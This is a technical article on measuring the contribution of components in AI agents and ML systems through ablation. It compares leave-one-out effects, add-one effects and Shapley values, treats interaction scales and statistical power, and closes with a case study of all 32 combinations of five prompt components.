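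The formula implies that the loss from removing both stages equals the sum of their leave-one-out effects minus I_ij. When the interaction is negative, removing the pair lowers the score by more than that sum. Retrieval and planning have an interaction of 62 − 40 − 55 + 25 = −8, so removing both lowers the invented agent's score by 37 points instead of 22 + 7 = 29. A positive interaction means that the two losses partly overlap. Removing retrieval and checking lowers the score by 22 points instead of 24, because the checker had no effect without documents.

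Leave-one-out ablation can miss more when larger groups of components overlap. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed eleven attention heads from GPT-2-small on the task of naming the recipient of a gift. The group contained the primary heads, which normally supply the name, and the backups that take over when those are missing. Removing all eleven reduced the model's margin in favor of the right name by 1.30, from 2.57, while the reductions from removing each head alone added up to only 0.67. Removing only the primary heads reduced the margin less than a quarter as much as removing the whole group. For a random group of the same size, the joint reduction was about equal to the sum of the single ones, so the excess came from the overlap among these heads and not from the number removed.

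A negative interaction may mean that one component was counteracting the other rather than serving as its spare. Ahmad and colleagues cite an attention head in GPT-2-small that suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict. The same could happen in an agent whose checking stage rejects some good answers along with the bad ones. If removing the planner leaves fewer answers for the checking stage to reject, the measured loss will be smaller than the planner's help to the other stages.

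### When a useful stage becomes harmful

Overlap between stages can reduce a stage's leave-one-out effect to zero, and interference can make it negative. Suppose another agent solves 50% of its tasks with neither stage, 56% with a stage that rewrites the user's question, 70% with retrieval, and 66% with both. The rewriter makes questions clearer for the model but drops the exact names that retrieval depends on. Its add-one effect is +6 points, but its leave-one-out effect is −4, because the joint term is 66 − 56 − 70 + 50 = −10.

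The sign reverses because the joint term outweighs the rewriter's separate gain. The rewriter's Shapley value is 6 − 5 = +1, so a developer who keeps every stage with a positive Shapley value would keep it, although deleting it would improve the agent by four points. Leave-one-out ablation leads to the right decision here, but only while retrieval stays in place. If the search service later fails, the agent will do better with the rewriter than without it.

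A negative leave-one-out effect alone isn't evidence of interference, because the stage could be harmful in every combination. Showing that the other stages are responsible requires a run with a different combination in which the same stage helps.

A stage can also hurt when added alone but help in combination with another. For example, a checking stage with no documents may reject correct answers at random and so have a negative add-one effect, but become useful once a retrieval stage supplies documents to check against. Someone who builds an agent one stage at a time and discards any stage that doesn't help immediately will miss such combinations.

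### Interaction depends on the scale

The independent filters have a joint term of −81 points, even though neither influences the other, because their effects are measured in percentage points. With both filters, 1% of attacks succeed; with one, 10%; and with neither, 100%. Removing a filter raises attack success by 9 points if the other is present and by 90 if it isn't, but multiplies it by ten in either case.

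The interaction disappears on a logarithmic scale. The base-10 logarithms of the three success rates are −2, −1 and 0, so each filter has an effect of one unit whether or not the other is present, and the two effects add up to two. More generally, if independent filters let through fractions q₁ and q₂ of the attacks, both together let through q₁q₂, and log(q₁q₂) = log q₁ + log q₂. Missing filters correspond to risk factors in health research. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that when the effects of two risk factors multiply, or do more than multiply, having both increases risk by more than the sum of the separate increases.

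Identical filters still interact on the logarithmic scale. Removing one leaves attack success unchanged, and removing the second multiplies it by ten. The scale therefore distinguishes filters that catch the same attacks from filters that interact only because attack success is limited to 100 percentage points. Real filters usually fall between these two cases because they tend to miss some of the same attacks.

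*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, shows that an interaction can depend on the scale of the outcome. It simulates 1,000 observations whose outcome is the exponential of x₁ + x₂ plus noise. The interaction between x₁ and x₂ is significant in a regression on the outcome but not in a regression on its logarithm. Statisticians call such an interaction removable. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both affect the outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. A claim that two stages "do not interact" is therefore incomplete without the scale.

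Changing the scale can even reverse the direction of an interaction. Suppose 1% of attacks succeed against a gateway with filters A and B, 5% succeed without A, 4% without B, and 12% without either, because other layers still block the rest. In percentage points, the filters look redundant because removing both raises attack success by 11, more than the 4 + 3 = 7 from removing each alone. But removing A multiplies attack success by five when B is present and only by three when B is absent. In ratio terms, A is more effective alongside B, because the two filters catch different attacks more often than chance would predict.

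*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) notes that changing the scale cannot remove a reversal in the sign of an effect. For example, if rewriting questions raises the score without retrieval and lowers it with retrieval, it will do so on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. The review also warns against choosing a scale that nobody can interpret just to remove an interaction.

The purpose of the ablation should decide the scale. *Annual Research Review*, which deals with risk factors for developmental disorders, recommends absolute differences for public health and ratios for studying mechanisms in which one stage follows another. An operator deciding whether to keep paying for a filter should use points, because they show how many more attacks will get through. A researcher who wants to know whether the filters work independently should use logarithms. Logarithms fail when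 removing a stage reduces the score to zero, as with the two necessary steps, because zero has no logarithm.

### Double Q-learning in Rainbow

A well-known ablation in reinforcement learning may contain a case of hidden redundancy. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) combined six published improvements to DQN, an agent that had learned to play Atari games from the screen. They trained the combined agent and six versions that each lacked one improvement, and compared them on 57 games. Performance dropped a lot when they removed either prioritized replay, which makes the agent revisit the experiences it can learn most from, or multi-step learning, which uses several successive rewards at once. The full agent did better than either of these versions in 53 games. Removing double Q-learning, the possibly redundant improvement, made little difference to the median score.

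Adding double Q-learning alone to DQN raised the median score from 79% to 117% of a human expert's. The two scores come from different publications, so this add-one effect of 38 points is approximate. DQN estimates the future reward from each possible action and learns from the highest estimate, which tends to be too high because actions the agent has overestimated are more likely to rank first. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and estimating its value with another.

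Hessel and colleagues looked for the reason by comparing the trained agents' predictions with the rewards they then collected. Distributional learning, another of the six improvements, predicts how likely each possible total reward is, and the researchers had limited those totals to the range from −10 to +10. The true totals were often above 10, so the agents underestimated them. Hessel and colleagues suggest that this limit counteracts the overestimation that double Q-learning is meant to correct, and that double Q-learning may matter more if the range is widened.

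That explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. Testing it directly would require training four agents, with the narrow range and a wider one, each with and without double Q-learning, to see whether the effect of double Q-learning grows with the range. Training time helps explain why they stopped at single removals, since a full run took about ten days on one graphics processor, and six components form 15 pairs and 64 combinations. A small median effect could also arise because removing double Q-learning helped in some games and hurt in others, and these differences can offset each other in the median even if no other component serves the same function.

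Results from one set of tasks may not carry over to another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which Obando-Ceron and Castro revisited Rainbow and argued that smaller benchmarks can reveal different interactions among its components. Small benchmarks also take less compute, which makes it practical to run the combinations that Hessel and colleagues left out.

### Duplicated agents

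It is easy to construct a case with language-model agents in which leave-one-out ablation fails completely. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes three agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Any one of them alone earns the full score, so every leave-one-out effect is 14 − 14 = 0. The Shapley value gives each agent equal credit of 14/3 points.

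Removing two agents at a time doesn't reveal this redundancy either. Whichever two are removed, the third still earns 14 points, so the pairwise interaction is 14 − 14 − 14 + 14 = 0. The joint terms are +14 for each single agent, −14 for each pair and +14 for all three, and they cancel in every formula that starts from the full system and removes one or two agents. Only a run without all three shows that the system needs at least one of them.

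Jiang and colleagues also compared leave-one-out effects with Shapley values on 50 medical questions from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers against a list of criteria. Three agents worked on separate parts of each question, and the researchers scored every combination of agents to calculate the Shapley values exactly. The leave-one-out effects differed from these values by an average of 15.08 points per question, summed over the agents. When the researchers assumed that every agent had an identical clone, all the leave-one-out effects became zero and the error rose to 21.18, which is simply the average size of the Shapley values, summed the same way. The researchers' own method, which estimates contributions from the transcript of a single run, has the same scores with and without clones. The cloning thus appears to have changed only the leave-one-out results, so the comparison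 isn't evidence that the researchers' method withstands redundancy.

The error of 15.08 without clones is more informative because it shows that the agents interacted, although Jiang and colleagues say they designed the workflow to have no interaction effects. Without interactions, every leave-one-out effect would have equaled the Shapley value. In one question the Shapley values of agents A, B and C were 3, 11 and 0, and the leave-one-out effects were 0, 8 and 0. Cooperation among the agents, which the paper gives as the reason for the shortfall, would have made the leave-one-out effects larger than the Shapley values. If C made no difference in any combination, A alone would have earned 6 points, B alone 14, and both together 14. The joint term for A and B was then −6, because B's answer covered everything that A's did.

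The transcripts contain an example of such overlap. One criterion awarded 7 points for naming cutaneous leishmaniasis, a parasitic infection, as a possible cause of persistent ulcers on the arms of a patient from the North African desert. Agents A and B both named it, so removing either one left the criterion satisfied, and neither got leave-one-out credit for it. Removing both would have lost all 7 points.

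In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues either removed an agent from a medical-safety workflow or inserted strong false statements into its output. They then expressed each agent's loss as a share of the losses from all five agents. The agent that assessed risk accounted for 5% of the losses from removal but 35% of those from false statements. The next agent, which recommended what the patient should do, accounted for 78% of the losses from removal and 32% of those from false statements. This is probably because the later agent could work out the risk itself when the assessment was missing, but relied on the assessment when it was false. The 35% also includes the harm that false statements do, so it doesn't isolate the risk assessor's contribution either.

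## Sampling error in ablation results

When the developers of the hypothetical three-stage agent removed the checking stage, its score fell from 62% to 60%. If they used 500 tasks, the agent solved ten fewer, and the full agent might easily solve ten fewer if they ran it again. A different set of 500 tasks might also have given a different result. Small leave-one-out effects are often no larger than these two kinds of noise.

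### Variation between runs and between tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when nothing changes between runs. They ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues reported in real software projects. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

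Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should make it always choose the most likely next token, did not reduce the variation. Small numerical differences in the software that runs the model can still change a token, and one changed token can change what the agent does next. In one case, two runs of the same agent began with 93 identical tokens. One run then searched a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

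Much of this noise comes from borderline tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran one agent five times on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Grading by an LLM also adds noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that use tools and images, graded the same recorded runs three times and found standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points for two models. Three repetitions give only a rough estimate, but full reruns of agents built on those models varied by similar amounts, 1.21 and 0.70 points.

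Even an agent that always gave the same answers would score differently on a different set of tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two sources. Let D be the full system's score on a task minus the reduced system's score on the same task. Then

Var(D) = Var_tasks(E_runs[D]) + E_tasks(Var_runs[D]).

The first term is the variation in the stage's average effect from task to task, and the second is the average variation between runs of the same task. Repeating runs reduces only the error from the second term. Repeating runs is enough for a developer who cares only about those tasks, but most want to know how the stage will perform on others.

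For a fixed total number of runs, it is better to add tasks than to repeat them. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the average score of one agent. With n tasks and T runs of each, the variance of that score is σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT), where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. When nT is fixed, the second term is constant and the first shrinks as n grows. Once the benchmark has no more tasks, only repeated runs can reduce the error further.

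Those repeats can be especially useful in an ablation, because comparing two variants on the same tasks cancels much of the noise from differences in task difficulty. In one comparison, Wang tested two models trained from the same starting model on SWE-bench Verified. The standard error from task sampling was only about a sixth of that from run-to-run variation, so averaging 36 runs would have reduced the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value.

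### Comparing the variants task by task

Suppose developers remove a stage and run both versions once on the same 500 tasks.

| | Reduced system solves the task | Reduced system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Full system solves the task | 260 | 40 |
| Full system fails | 25 | 175 |

The full system solves 300 tasks, or 60%, and the reduced system solves 285, or 57%, so the leave-one-out effect is 3 points. The standard error, which measures how much this estimate would typically vary if they repeated the experiment, depends on whether the calculation uses the pairing. If δ is the effect and d the share of tasks on which the systems disagree, the paired standard error is

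√[(d − δ²)/n] = √[(0.13 − 0.03²)/500] = 0.016,

or 1.6 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks gives √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.57 × 0.43)/500], or 3.1 points. The paired figure is smaller because the 435 tasks on which the systems agree contribute nothing to the difference.

McNemar's test uses only the 65 disagreements. If removing the stage had no effect, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either system. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25, in either direction, would then be about 0.08. This is the exact test's p-value, and it is above the usual 0.05 threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the systems runs from just below zero to just over 6 points.

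The more common version of the test approximates the exact coin-toss calculation, and the choice between them can matter when the p-value is near the threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two language models that differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054.

Most of the 65 disagreements could come from run-to-run variation. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, 11.5% of tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs of the same coding model at temperature zero. For another model the figure was 12.7%, close to the 13% disagreement in the table. If 12% of the invented tasks would also change between two identical runs, five runs of each version would halve the standard error to about 0.8 points. Developers can measure this variation by running the full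 system twice and analyzing the second run as if it were an ablation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of test to two samples from an unchanged model.

McNemar's test works only for binary outcomes, such as pass or fail. For graded scores, researchers can use a sign-flip test, as in *YouRA* (2026), which describes an agent for automated research. The test repeatedly reverses the signs of the paired differences at random and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed one. Another option is the paired bootstrap, which draws tasks at random with replacement, recalculates the difference and repeats this thousands of times. *Harness-Search* (2026) uses it to compare a three-role search system with a single agent that has the same kind of tools. The three-role system scored 3.41 points higher,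 with a 95% interval from 1.29 to 5.55.

### How many tasks an ablation needs

An experiment's power is its probability of finding a statistically significant result when an effect of a given size exists. For a paired comparison at the 5% level with 80% power, the required number of tasks is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (d − δ²)/δ².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting the hypothetical 3-point effect takes about 1,100 tasks with pairing and about 4,200 per version without it. Kotawala found a smaller reduction in 40 comparisons of language models, where the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many tasks. Versions of one agent often resemble each other more than different models do, so pairing may help more in ablations.

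An ablation on 500 tasks has about 46% power to detect a true effect of 3 points. An estimate would have to exceed 3.1 points to be significant, so any significant estimate would overstate that effect. Researchers who publish only their significant ablations will therefore tend to exaggerate what their stages contribute.

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest effect that an experiment can reliably detect, roughly 2.8√(d/n), which is 4.5 points for the invented example. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of 322 items for systems that route requests, applies the same formula with a stricter 1% significance level. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of items on average, so the benchmark can reliably distinguish two of them only if they differ by at least 3.6 points, and the largest gap between any two is 2.8 points.

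If the developers care only about a fixed set of tasks, they can instead calculate how many runs they need. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each agent needs about nine runs to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. Their calculation doesn't include the error from choosing those tasks.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) treats score differences in its component ablations as noise if they are below 0.05 with two runs per variant or below 0.035 with four, as expected if doubling the runs divides the error by √2. The ablations with four runs used two identical machines. The full configuration's scores differed by up to 0.03 between them, which is almost enough to be mistaken for the effect of a component.

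### Why interactions need more runs

A pairwise interaction combines the scores of four variants, while a leave-one-out effect combines two. If each variant's score is an independent estimate with variance σ²/n, the leave-one-out effect has variance 2σ²/n and the interaction has variance 4σ²/n. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the leave-one-out effect therefore takes 2n tasks per variant, or 8n runs in total, which is four times the 2n runs needed for the leave-one-out effect.

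The invented three-stage agent had an interaction of −8 points between retrieval and planning. If each of the four scores came from a separate set of 500 tasks, the standard error would be 4.3 points, and the 95% interval would run from about −16 to just above zero. Even with 2,000 runs and a fairly large interaction, developers could not tell whether the stages overlap. Detecting an interaction as large as a leave-one-out effect takes about four times as many runs as detecting the effect with the same power, and detecting one half that size takes about 16 times as many.

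Running all four variants on the same tasks usually reduces sampling error, because calculating the interaction within each task cancels much of the difference in task difficulty. Developers can then estimate the standard error from the variation in these per-task values. The run-to-run noise from the four variants still adds up.

### Testing several stages

Five independent tests of stages that have no effect, each at the 5% level, have a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each of the five is run at the 1% level. Detecting the 3-point effect then requires about 1,700 tasks instead of about 1,100.

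Holm's method limits false alarms as well as Bonferroni's does and rejects at least as many false null hypotheses. With five stages, it compares the smallest p-value with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *YouRA* applies it to two comparisons with rival research agents, with p-values of 0.006 and 0.044. Holm's thresholds are 0.025 and 0.05, so both differences remain significant. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.025 for both, so the second would not be significant.

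Leave-one-out comparisons are not fully independent because they share the same full-system baseline. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) compared one run of each ablated harness on 241 tasks with a single run of the full harness from a separate batch. If that full-harness run scored high by chance, every component would look more useful than it is. The researchers had other full-harness runs, and averaging across runs would have reduced this risk.

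Showing that two stages each have an effect doesn't establish which matters more. The difference between their leave-one-out effects equals the difference between the two reduced systems' scores, so the developers should compare those systems directly. If removing one stage lowers the score by 3 points and removing the other lowers it by 2, detecting the 1-point difference would take about 10,000 tasks at the 13% disagreement rate.

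### Tasks that resemble each other

The formulas above assume that tasks are independent, but benchmarks often contain groups of related tasks. *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, a web framework, and 75 from SymPy, a mathematics library. A stage that suits Django could raise the score on many tasks at once without helping much elsewhere.

In an extreme case, the invented benchmark might consist of 250 tasks and a near-copy of each, with the same result on both. The effect would still be 3 points, but its true standard error would be 2.3 points instead of 1.6. Kotawala reports a large correction for two models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. Accounting for the grouping of questions by subject raised the number needed to separate the models from 432 to 13,621, because the gap between them came mainly from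 a few subjects.

The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026), which ablates the instructions in agent harnesses, keeps tasks from the same floorplan together when it resamples. It also notes that running the same 2,133 tasks with new random seeds doesn't create a new sample of tasks. Treating five runs of 500 tasks as 2,500 independent tasks would make the standard error too small.

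### Stages chosen on the same benchmark

Developers often try several stages on a benchmark, keep the ones that raise the score, and then use the same benchmark for the ablation. Suppose they try ten stages that have no effect, and each estimated effect has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. On average, the best-looking stage will appear to add about 2.5 points. If the ablation reuses the same runs, it will show the same false gain.

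New runs remove the part of this gain that came from lucky runs, but not the part that came from the particular tasks. A fair test needs tasks that played no role in choosing the stage. *HarnessMinusMinus* fixed the changes to its instructions before seeing any new results on the test tasks, but the tasks were already public, so earlier design choices could still have favored them.

### Showing that a stage makes little difference

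The 3-point effect in the example was not significant, but its confidence interval included losses of up to 6 points, so the result is not evidence that the stage is useless. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, makes the same argument about claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None of the 16 such claims Singh audited stated in advance how large a difference would count as negligible.

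The equivalence margin is the largest effect that counts as negligible. The standard method, two one-sided tests, shows equivalence at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. Suppose the full system and a version without one stage attempt the same 500 tasks, and 30 tasks are solved only by the full system and 28 only by the other version. The effect is 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −2.1 to 2.9. This establishes equivalence within 3 points but not within 2. At this rate of disagreement, a 2-point margin would need about 2,500 tasks for 80% power, even if the true effect were zero. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

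A developer who wants to delete a stage to save money needs to rule out only a large loss, so they need to check only the upper end of the interval. The margin should reflect how many failed tasks the savings are worth, and the developer should set it before seeing the results. Otherwise they may be tempted to choose the smallest margin that contains the interval. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins calculated afterward, but only as limits on how large the effect could be, not as proof of equivalence.

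A stage can also have a statistically significant effect that is too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares language models on puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models. All were at most 4.8 points, within its equivalence margin of 10 points. That margin would be too wide for most ablations. With enough tasks, the invented agent's planning stage would count as making no practical difference, even though removing it lowers performance by 7 points.

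## A complete test of five agent components

A leave-one-out ablation of five components covers only six of their 32 on/off combinations. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports results for all 32, so readers can use its tables to work out which components a leave-one-out ablation would have removed and look up how well the agent scored without them.

### The experiment

The five components are planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each is a block of 258 to 447 characters in the model's instructions. For example, the planning block tells the model to decide before each action what information it still needs, and the memory block tells it to keep track of the facts it has confirmed. The paper's abstract lists self-reflection and retrieval as the last two components, but the prompts in its appendix are for structured reasoning and reflection.

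The researchers ran the 32 combinations in three settings. In two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) describes this dataset as about 113,000 question-answer pairs based on Wikipedia that require reasoning over several documents. In the third setting, the 8B model worked on grade-school math problems from GSM8K.

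The score on HotpotQA is F1, which here measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. A difference of 0.01 is one point. Every agent had four reasoning steps per task. The researchers repeated some of the 8B runs on HotpotQA with ten random seeds, but the 70B and GSM8K results come from a single seed.

### Four components that seem harmful

With all five components, the 70B model scored 0.372. The table shows the leave-one-out effects. For each component other than tools, it also shows the effect of adding that component to tools alone and its average effect across the eight combinations of the other components that include tools.

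| Component | Score without it | Leave-one-out effect | Effect when added to tools alone | Average effect with tools present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.096 | +0.276 | – | – |
| Planning | 0.405 | −0.033 | +0.030 | −0.018 |
| Memory | 0.434 | −0.062 | +0.043 | −0.010 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.383 | −0.011 | +0.022 | +0.008 |
| Reflection | 0.429 | −0.057 | +0.072 | +0.023 |

Someone who had only the leave-one-out effects would keep tools and delete the other four components. If the effects were additive, this would raise the score by 0.163, to 0.535. But the agent with tools alone scored 0.369, slightly less than the full system.

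The agent with tools and reflection tied for the highest score, 0.441, with the agent that also had structured reasoning. Adding reflection raised the score of seven of the eight combinations that had tools but not reflection. The exception was the combination of all four other components. Leave-one-out ablation tests reflection only on that combination, so it misjudges reflection's effect.

Removing one component at a time and repeating the ablation after each removal would have worked much better. The first round removes memory, which brings the score to 0.434, and the second removes planning, which brings it to 0.441. The third removes structured reasoning without lowering the score. In the next round, removing reflection would lower the score to 0.369, so the developer would stop with the best agent after running 15 combinations.

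These figures come from one run of 100 questions, and the sign changes in the table may be largely due to chance. All five leave-one-out effects use the full agent's score, and every effect in the next column uses the score of the agent with tools alone. Those two agents ranked 14th and 15th of the 16 with tools. If both scored low by chance, the other four components would seem to hurt the full agent and help the agent with tools alone. If both had scored 0.402, the average for agents with tools, reflection's leave-one-out effect would be −0.027 and its effect on tools alone would be +0.039. Structured reasoning would also then help the full agent and hurt the one with tools alone. The researchers found no significant gap between the full agent and the best one (p = 0.13).

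### Three measures for the smaller model

The 8B model scored 0.047 with no components and 0.210 with all five, a gain of 0.163. Its 32 scores give these values:

| Component | Leave-one-out effect | Add-one effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.183 | +0.237 | +0.177 |
| Planning | −0.003 | −0.037 | −0.029 |
| Memory | −0.044 | +0.028 | −0.016 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.068 | +0.052 | +0.027 |
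| Reflection | 0.000 | +0.003 | +0.004 |

Tools matter most by all three measures, but the sign of memory's effect depends on the measure. The Shapley value of tools is 109% of the total gain because planning and memory have negative values. The paper claims that tool use captures 70% of the scaffold's value, a figure that comes from dividing by the sum of the five Shapley values with their signs ignored, not by the total gain.

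Structured reasoning has a positive value in every column, yet adding it to an agent with only tools lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217. The tools-only agent scored highest of all 32 combinations. A reader who followed any of the three measures would keep structured reasoning and so miss that agent.

Leave-one-out ablation is still useful here. Deleting planning and memory, the two components with negative effects, leaves an agent that scored 0.271, the second-best result. Reflection's effect was zero, but deleting it as well lowers the score to 0.217.

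### What ten seeds changed

With one seed, removing memory from the full 8B agent raised its score from 0.210 to 0.254. Averaged over ten seeds, removing memory lowered the score from 0.177 to 0.170. The leave-one-out effect of memory therefore changed from −0.044 to +0.007, so the one-seed result was not a good reason to delete memory.

The advantage of tools alone over the full agent was more robust. It was 0.074 with one seed and 0.056 over ten (0.233 versus 0.177, p = 0.023). The researchers also tested six ways of extending the tools-only agent. Five lowered the score, and four of the six comparisons remained significant after Holm's correction. There is good evidence that this small model answers these questions better with fewer instructions, but much weaker evidence for any ranking of the other four components.

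The single-seed scores of these two agents were 5.1 and 3.3 points above their ten-seed averages. Apart from the effect of tools, most of the leave-one-out effects in either table are no larger than these gaps. Errors shared by all agents in a run would partly cancel when one score is subtracted from another, but the change in memory's effect suggests that a good deal of noise remains.

### How much the components interact

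The researchers conclude that the components' effects on HotpotQA are mainly additive. They fitted a regression in which each component adds a fixed amount to the 8B model's score, whatever else is present. It explained 91.6% of the variance among the 32 combinations. Adding a term for each of the ten pairs of components raised this to 93.7%. But when predicting each combination from the other 31, the regression explained 87.2% of the variance without the pairwise terms and 74.8% with them, so those terms were probably fitting noise.

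Most of the 91.6% comes from tools, which account for 86.1% by themselves. Agents with tools scored from 0.142 to 0.284 and agents without them from 0.000 to 0.099, so any model that includes the presence of tools will predict well. A developer who has already decided to keep tools needs to know what to do about the other four components. Among the 16 agents with tools, a regression without interactions explains only 37% of the variance. On average, four irrelevant variables would explain about 27% of the variance in 16 observations of pure noise. The remaining 63% could be interaction or chance, and one seed per combination isn't enough to separate the two.

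Some of the study's evidence for interaction is no firmer. The researchers tested for submodularity, which requires that a component's marginal effect never increase as other components are added. They found violations in 183 of 325 comparisons (56.3%), but acknowledge that this rate is compatible with the 50% expected by chance. They put more weight on the ratios between the marginal effects they compared. The median ratio was 0.52, and submodularity requires ratios of at least 1. But noise also lowers this median. If two marginal effects are equal and their estimates are equally noisy, the ratio of the estimates is below 1 about half the time when they have the same sign, and always when they have opposite signs. The median can therefore fall below 1 without any interaction.

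In 18 of the 20 largest violations, the component's effect changed sign. For example, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.068 when added to tools, but raised it by 0.094 when added to planning, tools and reflection. None of the 20 is significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 325 comparisons. The researchers also picked these cases for their size, so chance has probably exaggerated them.

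The largest interaction term in the HotpotQA data for the 8B model involves tools, structured reasoning and reflection together. The researchers estimate it at +0.175, with a 95% interval from +0.003 to +0.351, and call it exploratory. Their p-value of 0.027 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.054. The term equals the interaction between structured reasoning and reflection with tools, +0.126, minus the same interaction without tools, −0.048. More than a quarter of it therefore comes from the agents without tools, which could barely answer the questions. The same calculation for the 70B model gives −0.054, so the 70B results do not support it.

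### When adding one component at a time fails

The strongest evidence of interaction comes from GSM8K. With tools alone, the 8B model solved 22% of the problems, and adding any other single component lowered the score. A developer who starts from tools and keeps only additions that help would stop there. But the agent with tools, structured reasoning and reflection solved 43%, while the full agent solved 24%. On HotpotQA, the same procedure finds the best-scoring combination for both models, which is tools alone for the 8B model and tools with reflection for the 70B model.

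The published figures also suggest which components interact on GSM8K. Structured reasoning and reflection each brought the score below 0.220 when added to tools, so their interaction with tools present is greater than

0.430 − 0.220 − 0.220 + 0.220 = 0.210.

The paper puts the three-way term on GSM8K at only about +0.01. That term is the difference between the pair's interaction when tools are present and when they are absent, so the interaction must also be at least about 0.20 without tools. This is plausible for math problems, which require several steps of reasoning but no searching. An additive model would not capture an effect of this size, however well it fits HotpotQA.

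The result still needs to be replicated, because the researchers' p-value of 0.010 for the gap between the full agent and the best subset doesn't correct for picking the best of many subsets. Even so, the 21-point gain from tools alone is much larger than the differences among the HotpotQA agents with tools.

### A missing way to answer

The effect of tools combines the value of looking things up with the value of being told how to submit an answer. The tool block gives the model three commands, with the same functions as those in *ReAct* (2022), a method that alternates reasoning with actions. One searches for a Wikipedia page, another finds a passage on it, and the third submits the answer. Deleting the block therefore also deletes the instructions for submitting an answer. An agent without tools may get no credit for a correct answer because it presents the answer in the wrong form.

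The researchers acknowledge this confound, which affects half of the 32 combinations. It lowers the bare score and so inflates the add-one effect, leave-one-out effect and Shapley value of tools. It also makes the other components' add-one effects hard to interpret, because they are measured on agents that have not been told how to answer. Keeping the submission command in every combination and switching off only the two search commands would have isolated the value of search.

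The same problem may undermine a control for prompt length. The researchers replaced components with meaningless text of equal length, over three seeds. Agents with two real components scored 0.198, compared with 0.031 for padded agents. With four components, the scores were 0.177 and 0.024. The researchers conclude that the components' content, not their length, causes the interference. But if the padding replaced the tool block, the comparison mostly measures the loss of tools. If the tool block stayed in place, the padding cut a working agent's score to almost nothing, so length matters a great deal. A better control would add padding to the tools-only agent and compare it with the same agent plus a real component of equal length.

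The GSM8K scores also suggest that the agents may have kept the model from performing as well as it could. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, places the 8B model ahead of others of similar size on this benchmark. A Hugging Face discussion titled *GSM8K Evaluation Result* gives Meta's published score as 84.5% and a user's rerun as 76.95%. Those tests put worked examples in the prompt and used the instruction-tuned version of the model, so the comparison is rough, but the best agent in the study solved only 43%. All of the agents probably lost many problems to the step limit, the answer format or the instructions, and structured reasoning and reflection may have helped mainly by recovering some of those problems.

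### Wording, order and working modules

Because the components are prompt text, their measured effects depend on their wording. The researchers paraphrased them to produce three versions of the instructions. Tools alone beat the full agent in every version, by 3%, 20% and 13%. The ranking of six combinations changed considerably between versions, with correlations of only 0.14 to 0.49, where 1 would mean the same order.

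The order of the components can matter as much as which ones are included. In a preliminary test on 200 HotpotQA questions, the researchers tried five orders for each of five combinations. For planning and tools, the best and worst orders differed by 62%, about twice the 32% by which tools alone beat the full agent. A table of scores for 32 sets of components doesn't show this variation, since each set can appear in many orders.

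A prompt that tells a model to remember things is also a weak test of memory. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built agents from interchangeable modules, including memory systems that store and retrieve past experience. They measured the hourly profit of a simulated delivery worker controlled by GPT-5 mini, averaged over three runs. Replacing a basic memory with a more structured one called MemoryBank raised profit from 8.54 to 30.67 for an agent that used ReAct, and from 6.18 to 26.78 for one that made a plan before acting. Memory can evidently help an agent far more than it did in the 32 combinations.

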